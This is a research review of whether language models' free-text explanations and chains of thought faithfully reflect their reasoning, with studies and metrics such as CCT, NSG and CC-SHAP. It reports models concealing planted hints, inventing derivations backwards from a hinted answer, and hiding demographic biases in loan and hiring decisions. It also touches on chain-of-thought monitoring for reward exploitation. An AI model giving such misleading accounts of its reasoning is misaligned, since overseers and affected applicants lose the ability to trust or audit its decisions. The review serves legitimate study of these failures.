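Anthropic suggests as a possibility that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic.

By Anthropic's account, the tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and some of what it finds may be an artefact of the tools. The model could therefore have a carrying step that the researchers didn't see. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three other models don't seem to add by the school method either. They propose that these models, which represent numbers along a helix, add by a "Clock" algorithm that works like turning the hand of a clock. On a dial with ten hours,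 6 is six tenths of a turn and 9 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, so the hand stops at 5, the last digit of the sum.

Barez and colleagues classify the model's description of carrying as an omission because it leaves out the shortcuts the model used. That label seems too mild, since the model described a procedure that the traced paths don't follow.

Barez and colleagues also give a more general reason to expect omissions. A transformer does many things at once, but text describes them one after another. To find the square root of 144, a model might simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 is 144, run something like a square-root procedure and match the question to similar ones from its training. A sentence about only one of these would be true but incomplete. They cite an experiment by Lanham and colleagues (2023), who deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a chain of thought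 and found that the model still answered 12. The model can reach the same answer in more than one way, so even a correct step in the text may not have been needed.

### Explanations that contradict each other

A model that has learned what human explanations look like may write a good one for each input without the explanations agreeing with each other. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for such contradictions in the best explain-then-predict system trained on e-SNLI. This system uses recurrent networks, not a transformer. The search had four steps:

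1. Take an explanation that the system wrote for a premise and hypothesis.
2. Turn it into contradictory statements, by removing a "not" or by moving its content into the template for another label. For example, "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
3. Give each contradictory statement and the premise to a second network, which has learned to write a hypothesis that would lead to a given explanation.
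4. Run the original system on the new hypothesis, and check whether it outputs one of the contradictory statements word for word.

In one case, the premise describes a guy in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis that a guy is outside in the snow, the system predicted entailment and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." For the hypothesis that the guy is outside, it predicted contradiction and generated "Snowboarding is not done outside."

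Camburu and colleagues started from 9,824 test examples and found 1,044 pairs of contradictory explanations, 540 of them distinct. They checked 100 of the distinct pairs by hand and judged 82 of the new hypotheses realistic, which suggests about 443 realistic contradictions, or 4.5% of the test set. Their search accepted only exact matches, so it probably missed some. They also tried three times to find contradictions by hand and found none, so a user who reads one explanation at a time would be unlikely to notice the problem.

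Contradictory explanations are not necessarily unfaithful. Camburu and colleagues point out that a model might recognise a dog in a picture when answering one question but not when answering another, and both explanations would then be accurate. In the system they tested, a second network predicts the label from the explanation alone, so the absurd sentence about snowboarding did lead to the label "contradiction". It is still unclear why the first network wrote opposite sentences about the same activity.

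Current models can contradict themselves too. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes a moral dilemma in which a car will kill four men if it continues and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. That principle would have had the car continue both times, whereas the victims' sex predicts both choices, since the men die in each. There was only one response to each version, so chance could have played a part, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

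### Hints that change the answer but not the text

Researchers can look for hidden influences more directly by planting one, as Turpin and colleagues did in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options of multiple-choice questions in the prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position, such as B. As Barez and colleagues report, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position for a new question, even when it was wrong. Their chains of thought argued in detail for the chosen option and never mentioned the pattern. Across a suite of tasks, biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36%.

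Both models are old, and neither is a *reasoning model*, one trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added a hint to the prompt, such as "the answer is C", and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. According to Barez and colleagues, the models usually chose the hinted answer, and often would have answered differently without the hint. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

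Training a model to reason does seem to make it more likely to mention planted hints. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks this training. DeepSeek-R1's 39% and 59% figures come from different experiments, so neither is a fixed property of the model.

The Anthropic researchers also traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation on a trigonometry problem that came with a hint that the answer was 4. The problem required the cosine of a large number, which the model can't easily compute. The model wrote a step-by-step derivation that used a cosine of 0.8 to reach 4, but the trace showed that it had worked backwards from the hint to find a cosine that would give that answer. For an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, the trace did show the step that the model had written down,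 computing the square root of 64. The same model can therefore write a faithful chain of thought for one problem and an invented one for another, and readers can't tell the two apart from the text alone.

### Biases that nobody planted

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on standard benchmarks without planted hints and still found unfaithful reasoning. Planted hints could exaggerate the problem, since real prompts rarely contain the answer. One sign of unfaithfulness the paper describes is giving the same answer to contradictory questions. If a model answers "yes" both to whether river A is longer than river B and to whether B is longer than A, with a different argument each time, at least one argument can't be the real reason. Reasoning models did better than others, but their chains of thought were still not entirely faithful.

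Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, measured which factors the chains of thought left out. They had seven models decide on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. A separate language model read 30 applications for each task and proposed factors that might matter, such as the applicant's gender or the tone of the writing. For each factor, a language model then rewrote applications in two versions meant to differ only in that factor.

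A single changed decision could be due to chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted the changes in each direction. The size of a bias is

$$\Delta=\frac{|D^+|-|D^-|}{n}$$

where n is the number of applications, $D^+$ is the set of applications that the model accepted only in the version with the factor, and $D^-$ the set it accepted only in the other version. They reported a bias if the two counts differed significantly and the model gave the factor as a reason in no more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.

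Two loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the debt-to-income ratio, and approved the other on the stated grounds that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across all 2,500 applications, it approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed.

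The 12.4% figure somewhat overstates how much the text hides. The significance level that Arcuschin and colleagues report implies roughly 350 changed decisions, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. If the 130 changed by chance, about 130 of the 220 probably did too, and religion would account for only about 90 of the 350. Perfectly accurate explanations would then cite religion in about a quarter of the cases, which is still twice the observed rate.

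In the hiring task, five of the seven models favoured female candidates, though their rationales did not include this, and five favoured candidates with names or affiliations associated with Black people. These effects were mostly between 3 and 5 points. A researcher might not have thought to test some of the factors. For example, both Gemma models approved more loans when the application was in formal language, by 3.3 and 4.4 points.

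About a third of the reported biases are less certain because their 95% confidence intervals include zero. Rewriting an application can also change more than one factor, and the researchers discarded 42% of the proposed factors for this reason. "Bias" here means only that a factor shifts decisions, whether or not it should.

Another problem is deciding what counts as mentioning a factor. Grok 4.1 Fast often commented on applicants' backgrounds, mentioning one race-related factor in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But on loan applications, Grok described such factors as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count this as a mention, although the statement would be false if the factor did affect the decision.

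Reasoning training helped less here than with planted hints. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, had as many unmentioned biases in the loan task as a related model without that training. This may be because a hint like "the answer is C" is easier to refer to than the influence of an applicant's name, which may affect the decision through many small associations.

### When asking for reasons changes the decision

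The Arcuschin study used the same job applications as an earlier study by Karvonen and Marks (2025), which found larger biases of 6 to 12 points. Arcuschin and colleagues say the difference is consistent with Karvonen and Marks's finding that chain-of-thought reasoning reduces these biases. The two studies also differ in other ways, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

If reasoning does reduce bias, asking a model to reason can change the decisions an auditor is trying to check. Suppose a company has a model screen applications without written reasoning, and an auditor later runs the same applications but asks the model to reason step by step. The auditor may see fairer decisions than the ones the company acted on. Even if the explanations are faithful to the new decisions, they could mislead the auditor about the old ones.

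The change can also improve accuracy, as in Wei and colleagues' cafeteria problem. The steps that led the model to the correct answer can't explain why it answered 27 without them.

Herrewijnen and colleagues cite a finding that adding "Please answer this question" to a prompt can make a model less accurate. When a model changes its answer after being asked for reasons, the extra words in the prompt may therefore have caused the change, rather than the reasoning.

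If an auditor asks for reasons only after the model has answered, the request can't change the answer, but the model may describe a method it didn't use, as it did for 36 + 59.

### Is leaving out the hint unfaithful?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the conclusions others draw from hint experiments. They argue that an explanation has to compress a very large computation into a few sentences, so it will always leave something out. An explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete but still be accurate in what it includes.

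They first repeated the usual experiment with three small models. The hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, metadata containing the answer, or a pattern of black squares marking it. The hinted answer always differed from the model's original answer. When the model switched to the hinted answer, at least 80% of the chains of thought did not mention the hint.

Then they generated 128 responses to each question and estimated the probability that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. For the professor's remark and one model, Gemma 3 4B, this probability was close to 0.9 with 16 responses. For the other two models it stayed below 0.5, and for the metadata and black squares it barely rose at all. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many omissions are due to limited space. However, if each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the probability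 of at least one mention in 16 would already be

$$1-0.87^{16}\approx 0.89$$

So we would also expect this result from a model that usually omits the hint. A user normally reads one response rather than sixteen, so with such a model they would usually not see the hint mentioned.

Their other experiment is more convincing. It asks whether the hint changes the answer directly or through the chain of thought. Let x be the question and c the original chain of thought, $x_h$ the question with the hint and $c_h$ the chain of thought the model writes for it. If p is the probability of the hinted answer, then

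$$\text{direct effect}=p(x_h,c)-p(x,c),\qquad \text{indirect effect}=p(x,c_h)-p(x,c)$$

averaged over questions. For example, suppose the hinted answer has a probability of 0.10 with the original question and text. If adding the hint but keeping the old text raises it to 0.30, the direct effect is 0.20. If removing the hint but using the new text gives 0.35, the indirect effect is 0.25, and it must come from the text, because the hint is no longer there.

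For the professor's remark, the indirect effect was significantly different from zero for all three models on all three datasets, even though the chains of thought did not mention the remark. The direct effect was usually larger than the indirect effect for the metadata, and usually smaller for the black squares. This is good evidence that chains of thought often influence the answer and are not just written to justify it.

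A reader may not learn why the model gave its answer, because the text can reflect a hint's influence without showing where it came from, like the false total of 32 cm in the perimeter problem. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission is different from a false statement, and that hint experiments alone can't show that every written step is false. But if the professor's remark is the reason the model chose C instead of A, an explanation that omits the remark lacks the most important part.

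Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to judge whether a text mentions the hint, but it was unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real mentions. They repeated the comparisons with other faithfulness tests on texts that contained no hint words and reached the same conclusions.

### When the answer needs the text

A model can follow a hint like "the answer is C" without reasoning, because it only has to copy a letter, so the hint can affect the answer without appearing in the chain of thought. But if a model can't solve a ten-step problem without writing the steps down, its answer depends on the chain of thought. Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguish a chain of thought that rationalises an answer from one that computes it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses a similar view in the title of its 2025 post *CoT may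 be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* (cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, 2026).

Barez and colleagues accept part of this argument. They cite work in which chains of thought revealed that AI agents were exploiting flaws in their training rewards. To detect such behaviour, a monitor needs only some sign of the plan in the text, not a complete account of the computation. They conclude that researchers should assess faithfulness task by task.

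But a model can need the extra computation it gets from writing more tokens without needing their content. The row of dots did not help Wei and colleagues' models, but Barez and colleagues cite later work in which suitably trained models used meaningless filler tokens to solve problems they couldn't solve without them. In another study, models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. A model can also write down a wrong intermediate result and then ignore it. In one example, a model calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without noting the correction.

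A chain of thought can omit influences on the answer even when the model needs it to reach that answer. A model may need to write out a loan applicant's debts and income to reach a decision, but the applicant's religion may still affect how much weight the model gives those figures. The difficulty of a calculation is therefore better evidence that the model used the written steps than that nothing else influenced its answer.

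### What models can report about their own decisions

Better explanations are possible only if models have some information about what affects their answers. Cheah and colleagues tested whether Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B have it. They inserted words or phrases into questions and recorded whether each insertion changed the model's answer. They then fine-tuned each model to predict, with a yes or no, whether an insertion would change its answer. Fine-tuning raised the correlation between the predicted and real effects from almost zero to above 0.66.

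The models' explanations did not improve in the same way. Even when researchers asked directly for reasons, the fine-tuned models often did not mention the insertions they could correctly identify as influential. So an explanation can be unfaithful because the model does not use relevant information it has when writing it.

This experiment doesn't prove that the models examine their own computation. Some insertions, such as "secretly" in a story about helping a colleague, would probably change many models' answers, and a model could learn which insertions do this without access to its own workings. A stronger test would be to train a different model on the same data and see whether it predicts the changes equally well.

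*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* says a model's own explanations have an advantage over those from other models because of "privileged access to self-knowledge", while Herrewijnen and colleagues think genuine introspection is unlikely. These views are closer than they sound, because a model's explanation and its later answers come from the same parameters and so can reflect the same tendencies. If a model tends to associate chest pain with heart disease, it will probably mention chest pain in its explanation and also respond to it in the next patient. The explanation would then help predict the model's behaviour, even if the model never inspected how it reached the first answer.

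The same paper counts an explanation as highly misleading if all five models that read it wrongly predicted the original model's answer to a related question. Roughly 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, with the highest rates in very small models. In a task about predicting people's income, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as likely when the related question changed the person's education, and 1.25 times as likely when it changed their occupation. Changing sex, race or age made almost no difference. The paper concludes that explanations mislead mostly because models have trouble describing how they use the factors most relevant to the task, and less because they hide social bias.

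That is consistent with the results on loans and hiring. A bias of 3 to 5 points changes few individual decisions, so an explanation that omits it will rarely lead to a wrong prediction. The omission becomes visible only when someone compares many pairs of applications, but it can matter a great deal for a bank or employer that makes thousands of decisions.

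## How the faithfulness of free-text rationales is measured

To test whether a free-text rationale is faithful, researchers insert a word into the input and see whether the explanation mentions it, damage the written reasoning and see whether the answer changes, or check whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's other answers. These tests often lead to different conclusions about the same model. Researchers can't test a free-text rationale by deleting the tokens it marks, because it doesn't mark any.

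### Inserting a word and looking for it in the explanation

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) insert a word into the input and run the model again. If the answer changes, the word must have affected it, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention that word.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a model failing this test. The premise describes an older man sweeping the ground and another person entering a building, and the hypothesis is that an older man is outdoors. Qwen2.5-72B gave "neutral" a probability of 99.8% and explained that the man could be sweeping inside a building. When the researchers inserted "greyish" before "building" in the premise, the model gave "entailment" a probability of 93.8% and explained that sweeping the ground implies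 being outdoors, without mentioning the added word.

Atanasova and colleagues tested fine-tuned T5 models by inserting random adjectives and adverbs into the input, and by training a second model to find insertions that change the answer. For 46% of the examples in one set of commonsense questions, the second model found an insertion that changed the answer but did not appear in the explanation. With the random insertions included, the highest figure for any dataset and model was 59%. The search needs only one success per example, so these figures don't mean that half of all explanations are unfaithful. The four types of model they compared had similar results, with no consistent ranking.

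They also tested explanations by turning them back into inputs. For example, a researcher could turn the e-SNLI explanation "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it" into a premise about leaning over a truck and a hypothesis about touching it. If the stated reason is sufficient, the model should predict entailment again. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) reports that up to 14% of explanations were unfaithful by this test on e-SNLI and up to 40% on ComVE, a dataset of sentence pairs in which one sentence violates common sense. The conversion needs handwritten rules for each dataset, so some of the difference between the datasets may come from the rules.

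Failing the inserted-word test is more informative than passing it. An explanation that leaves out an influential word is incomplete, but one that includes the word may still be wrong about its role. The usual implementation searches only for the word or its stem, so it would accept any sentence containing "greyish", however illogical, and would probably count "the building is grey" as leaving the word out. An inserted word can also make the model focus on another part of the input. An explanation that cites that part would then fail the test even though it is largely right.

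*Walk the Talk?* changes whole concepts instead of inserting words, for example by deleting a person's race from a question. Deletion can fail if the model infers the race from the person's name. The answer then stays the same, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that race doesn't affect it. Replacing one race with another is less likely to have this problem, because the model can use the stated race.

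### Why an explanation should leave things out

A model can pass the inserted-word test by repeating the whole input as its explanation. The explanation then always contains the influential word but does not show which words mattered. Siegel and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their 2024 experiments with Llama 2. The table gives results for the largest model when it answered before explaining.

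| Dataset | Influential insertions left out of the explanation | Correlation of influence with mention (CCT) |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA (commonsense questions) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The ECQA explanations score as the most faithful on the older measure, but they tend to be long and repeat much of the question, so they mention inserted words whether or not those words had any effect.

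The last column is the *Correlational Counterfactual Test* (CCT), which rewards explanations for mentioning influential words more often than uninfluential ones. It also measures influence by degree. The older test counts a word that moves a label's probability from 49% to 51%, because the top label changes, but ignores one that moves it from 1% to 49%. CCT uses the total variation distance between the label probabilities before and after the insertion:

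$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

For "greyish", this distance is 0.94. CCT is the correlation, over many insertions, between the distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't).

Companies don't always publish the probabilities that CCT needs. Siegel and colleagues therefore proposed *Phi-CCT* in 2025, which records only whether the top label changed. Each insertion then falls into one of four groups. Here are 200 invented cases:

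| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the answer | a = 30 | b = 70 |
| Did not change it | c = 10 | d = 90 |

For two yes/no variables, the correlation is

$$\text{Phi-CCT}=\frac{ad-bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}=\frac{2700-700}{\sqrt{100\times100\times40\times160}}=0.25$$

The older test uses only the top row and gives 30/100, or 0.30. If a model mentions 90% of all inserted words, regardless of their effect, both rows become 90 and 10. The older test then gives 0.90, but Phi-CCT is zero because ad and bc are both 900. If the model mentions every inserted word, the older test gives 1. The correlation is then undefined because mention never varies, but Cheah and colleagues count it as zero, as they do for a model that never mentions the inserted word.

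Phi-CCT leaves out the probabilities that CCT uses, but loses little information by doing so. Across Siegel and colleagues' 2025 experiments, it accounted for 92% of the variation in CCT, while the older test accounted for only 9%.

Both correlations depend heavily on how often an insertion changes the answer. In the invented cases, the model mentioned 30% of the influential words and 10% of the others. If it kept those rates but only one insertion in 101 changed the answer, Phi-CCT would fall from 0.25 to about 0.07. Influential insertions are this rare in some tests, such as ComVE, where only 1.4% of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. When so few insertions change the answer, mentioning an uninfluential word lowers the correlation more than leaving out an influential one, so the same model appears more faithful when researchers ask for concise explanations.

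To correct for this, Siegel and colleagues ask for explanations of different lengths, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive". For each length, they plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of uninfluential ones, and then calculate the area under the curve, which they call F-AUROC. It is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect separation. The single pair of rates in the example, 30% and 10%, gives 0.6 regardless of how rare influential words are.

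"Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations" tested 75 models from 13 families. Larger models in a family generally gave more faithful explanations, as did models that were more accurate on the tasks. The paper cautions that these results may not carry over to models with an incentive to hide their reasons, because the tests used ordinary commonsense tasks, where the real reasons for an answer are often ones people would also accept. A model could also learn to exploit Phi-CCT by mentioning only adjectives and adverbs, since the words the test inserts into the input are always one or the other.

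### Damaging a chain of thought

With a chain of thought, researchers can edit the reasoning itself. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, made four kinds of change:

- They cut the text off early and asked for the answer.
- They inserted a mistake and let the model write the rest again.
- They replaced the text with dots.
- They reworded the beginning and let the model continue.

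If the answer depends on the reasoning, it should change in the first three cases but stay the same when the reasoning is reworded. In the cafeteria problem, for example, a researcher could change 23 − 20 = 3 to 23 − 20 = 4. A model that uses this step should then write 4 + 6 = 10 and answer 10. If it still answers 9, it may have ignored the step.

How much the answer depended on the chain of thought varied considerably between tasks. The dependence was strongest on AQuA and LogiQA, two sets of reasoning problems. Lanham and colleagues think this may be because the models could not do these tasks well without writing out the steps. However, the dependence was not strongly related to how much the chain of thought improved accuracy.

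An unchanged answer is hard to interpret because the model may have ignored its chain of thought, or noticed the mistake in it and recovered the right answer from the question. Parcalabescu and Frank object that the tests assume the model needs its chain of thought, when it often gains little from it. A changed answer is also hard to interpret, because a sentence cut off in the middle or a long row of dots is an off-distribution input. Zaman and Srivastava use a single "..." instead of repeated dots because they found it more reliable.

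All four changes test only causal faithfulness, so a chain of thought can pass these tests without showing where a step, such as the false total in the perimeter problem, came from.

### Comparing the words behind the answer and the explanation

If a model gives an answer because of certain words, we might expect the same words to influence its explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues used this idea to test whether labels and rationales are associated. They checked whether adding noise to the input affects the label and the rationale to a similar degree, and whether the tokens that matter for the label also matter for the rationale. The T5 models passed both checks, but Parcalabescu and Frank think the thresholds for "similar" were too loose.

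Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, *CC-SHAP*, gives a number instead of a pass or fail. They estimate each input token's Shapley value (its average effect over all orders of adding the tokens) for the answer, and turn these values into shares:

$$r_j=\frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i|\phi_i|}$$

They do the same for every token of the explanation and average the results, which gives a second list of shares. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the two lists. It is 1 if the answer and the explanation draw on the input in the same proportions, and can go as low as −1. If "secretly" has a share of 0.8 and "colleague" 0.2 in the answer, and these shares are reversed in the explanation, CC-SHAP is (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8)/(0.8² + 0.2²), or about 0.47.

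The method needs no edited inputs, but it takes about four minutes per example. Parcalabescu and Frank consider matching shares necessary for faithfulness. That seems too strict, because a model has to read the name Jordan to write "Jordan wanted to take credit", even though the name may have had no effect on its answer. Matching shares don't guarantee faithfulness either, because a model can use the same word in two different ways.

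They also ran their measure and the earlier tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. For Llama 2 7B on e-SNLI, the share of explanations that passed ranged from 1% in the hint test to 65% in the inserted-word test. GPT-2's scores in the chain-of-thought tests are weak evidence about its explanations, because this old and weak model hardly changed its answers in response to the edits. On e-SNLI it scored 100% in the hint and rewording tests, which count a stable answer as faithful, and 0% in the tests with truncation, mistakes and dots, which count a stable answer as unfaithful.

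### Predicting how the model answers a related question

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues start from the idea that a reader might want an explanation to show how the model will behave in similar cases. They also argue that many older tests, such as those with planted hints, stop working as models improve and are no longer misled by the hints. They quote Anthropic's statement, in its Claude Sonnet 4.5 document, that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for faithful reasoning.

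In their test, a model answers a question and explains its answer. It might judge whether a patient has heart disease, given the patient's age, type of chest pain and cholesterol. A second model, the predictor, receives the question and the answer, and has to predict how the first model will judge another patient who differs in one or two of these features. It predicts once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG):

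$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, it removes 9 of the 30 errors in every 100 predictions, so NSG is 0.09/0.30 = 0.30. A rise from 0.90 to 0.93 would also give 0.30, although it corrects only 3 predictions in 100. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, and a negative value means the explanation makes predictions worse.

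Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. Three of the datasets cover medical conditions, and the other four cover employees leaving their jobs, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Except for the moral dilemmas, the related questions came from real records in the same dataset, so they are much more natural than sentences with random adjectives. Five predictors made each prediction.

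Explanations from all 18 models improved prediction accuracy, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which gives an NSG of 11% to 37%. Averaged over models, NSG ranged from 6% for the moral dilemmas dataset to 43% for the diabetes dataset. For some combinations of model and dataset, the explanations made no measurable difference or made predictions worse.

Larger Qwen 3 models had higher scores, and Gemma 3 showed a similar trend, but the closed models showed no clear trend. Parcalabescu and Frank also found no trend with size. Greater size seems to make weak models' explanations more faithful, but it may not do the same for stronger models.

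A plausible explanation might help the predictor even if it were unrelated to the model it is meant to explain, so Mayne and colleagues compared models' own explanations with explanations from other model families. The table shows NSG for the three best models in each family.

| Family | The model's own explanation | Explanation by a model from another family |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
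| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanations helped the predictor by 1.7 to 4.3 points more than another model's explanations did, even when the other model was stronger. But the other model's explanations still provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what helps the predictor is information that another capable model would also have written, such as that chest pain and age matter for heart disease.

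The share of highly misleading explanations, meaning those that misled all five predictors, was 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 stated a principle in one moral dilemma but swerved in a second despite it. An inserted-word test would have missed this contradiction because it appears only when the model responds to the second dilemma.

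### Testing the tests

Explanations whose faithfulness is already known would help when two tests disagree. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create such explanations by changing the facts stored in a model. In one copy of the model, the capital of France is Berlin, and in another it is London. Both copies should answer "no" when asked whether Paris is the capital of France, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is therefore faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

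A good metric should give the faithful explanation the higher score. *Diagnosticity* is the share of pairs in which it does:

$$D=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{(u,v)\in Z}\mathbb 1\bigl(F(u)>F(v)\bigr)$$

Here F is the metric, Z is the set of pairs, u is the faithful explanation and v is the unfaithful one. Choosing at random would give 0.5. The tasks included checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects of a given type and answering questions that require several facts. In the main experiments, the researchers put the false fact in the prompt and used explanations written in advance. Each cell gives the result for Qwen2.5-7B, then Gemma-2-9B.

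| Metric | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted words | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |
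| Truncation | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| Dots | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Rewording | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |

The metrics performed poorly. On the same task, replacing the text with dots picked out the faithful explanation 82% of the time for one model and only 28% of the time for the other. Rewording did best. It scored slightly above 0.5 in all eight measurements, and the difference was statistically significant in five. No metric was significantly better than chance on questions that require several facts.

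The zeros in the first two rows exaggerate the metrics' weakness because both metrics give whole-number scores. The two explanations therefore usually tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. The chain-of-thought tests have the same problem if they record only whether the answer changed. For Qwen on facts, the test that replaces the text with dots then scores 0.008, compared with 0.824 when it uses the change in probability. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that continuous scores are better. Such scores are more useful for ranking two explanations, but part of the improvement comes from having fewer ties.

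The simulatability result doesn't count against Mayne and colleagues' measure either, because Zaman and Srivastava's version tests whether an explanation helps to predict the answer to the *same* question. "Because Berlin is the capital" and "because London is the capital" both reveal that the answer is "no", so they get the same score. A related question, such as whether Berlin is the capital of France, would distinguish them. This benchmark would be a good test of NSG, but nobody has yet reported NSG results on it.

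The benchmark also depends on the edits working, so Zaman and Srivastava checked which of the two explanations the edited model considered more probable. On analogies, the model gave a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation in fewer than half of the pairs. The edits there may have failed because they contradicted well-known facts, so the score of 0.939 is not good evidence for CC-SHAP. On fact checking, the edits seem to have worked almost every time, so the benchmark is less likely to explain the mixed results in that column.

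### Do these tests measure faithfulness at all?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs with each other or with its inputs, without examining the computation in between. A model could produce answers and explanations through separate internal processes that happen to agree. It could also contradict itself while using the same process for both. Self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it.

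This objection is correct if "faithful" means that an explanation describes the mechanism, and it applies to NSG too, because an explanation can lead to correct predictions of a model's behaviour without describing how the model works. Someone who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1 would correctly predict its answer to 47 + 38, but tracing the model's computation revealed no carrying. The borrowed explanations show this on a larger scale, since they were good predictors of a model's answers even though a different model had written them.

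Some users only need to predict a model's answers, not understand its mechanism. A hospital may want to know whether a model will treat older patients differently, and NSG measures how much the explanations help with that prediction. For someone worried that the model behaves well only while researchers are watching, looking inside it would be a better test. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average over ordinary cases can't give the worst-case guarantees that safety-critical uses may need.

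Herrewijnen and colleagues object to how researchers carry out the tests. They give three reasons for doubting tests that edit the input of a large language model:

- The same model can give different answers to the same input, so a single run proves little.
- Tiny changes, such as removing a comma, can change an answer.
- Edited text may be unnatural, which can lead the model to refuse or to fall back on what it learned in training. Models sometimes still predict a sentiment after every word expressing it is gone.

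The comma problem is serious for inserted-word tests. If almost any adjective before "building" would have changed Qwen's answer, then the word "greyish" itself was not the reason, and it is unclear what a faithful explanation should have mentioned. Researchers could check this by trying several words in the same place. CCT and Phi-CCT don't solve the problem, because they treat every change in the answer as an effect of the inserted word.

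NSG is more robust because its related questions come mostly from real records in a fixed template, so they don't differ in punctuation or in how strange their wording is. Randomness does affect it, because each model answered each question only once. To estimate how much, Mayne and colleagues had two models answer the questions many times. A predictor that always knew the model's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of 78% for Qwen3-32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, while the explanations reached 36% and 35%. Randomness therefore explains well under half of the shortfall from 100%. It can't easily explain why NSG is above zero, since random answers make a model harder to predict. A single contradiction is weaker evidence, because the model might have answered differently on another try.

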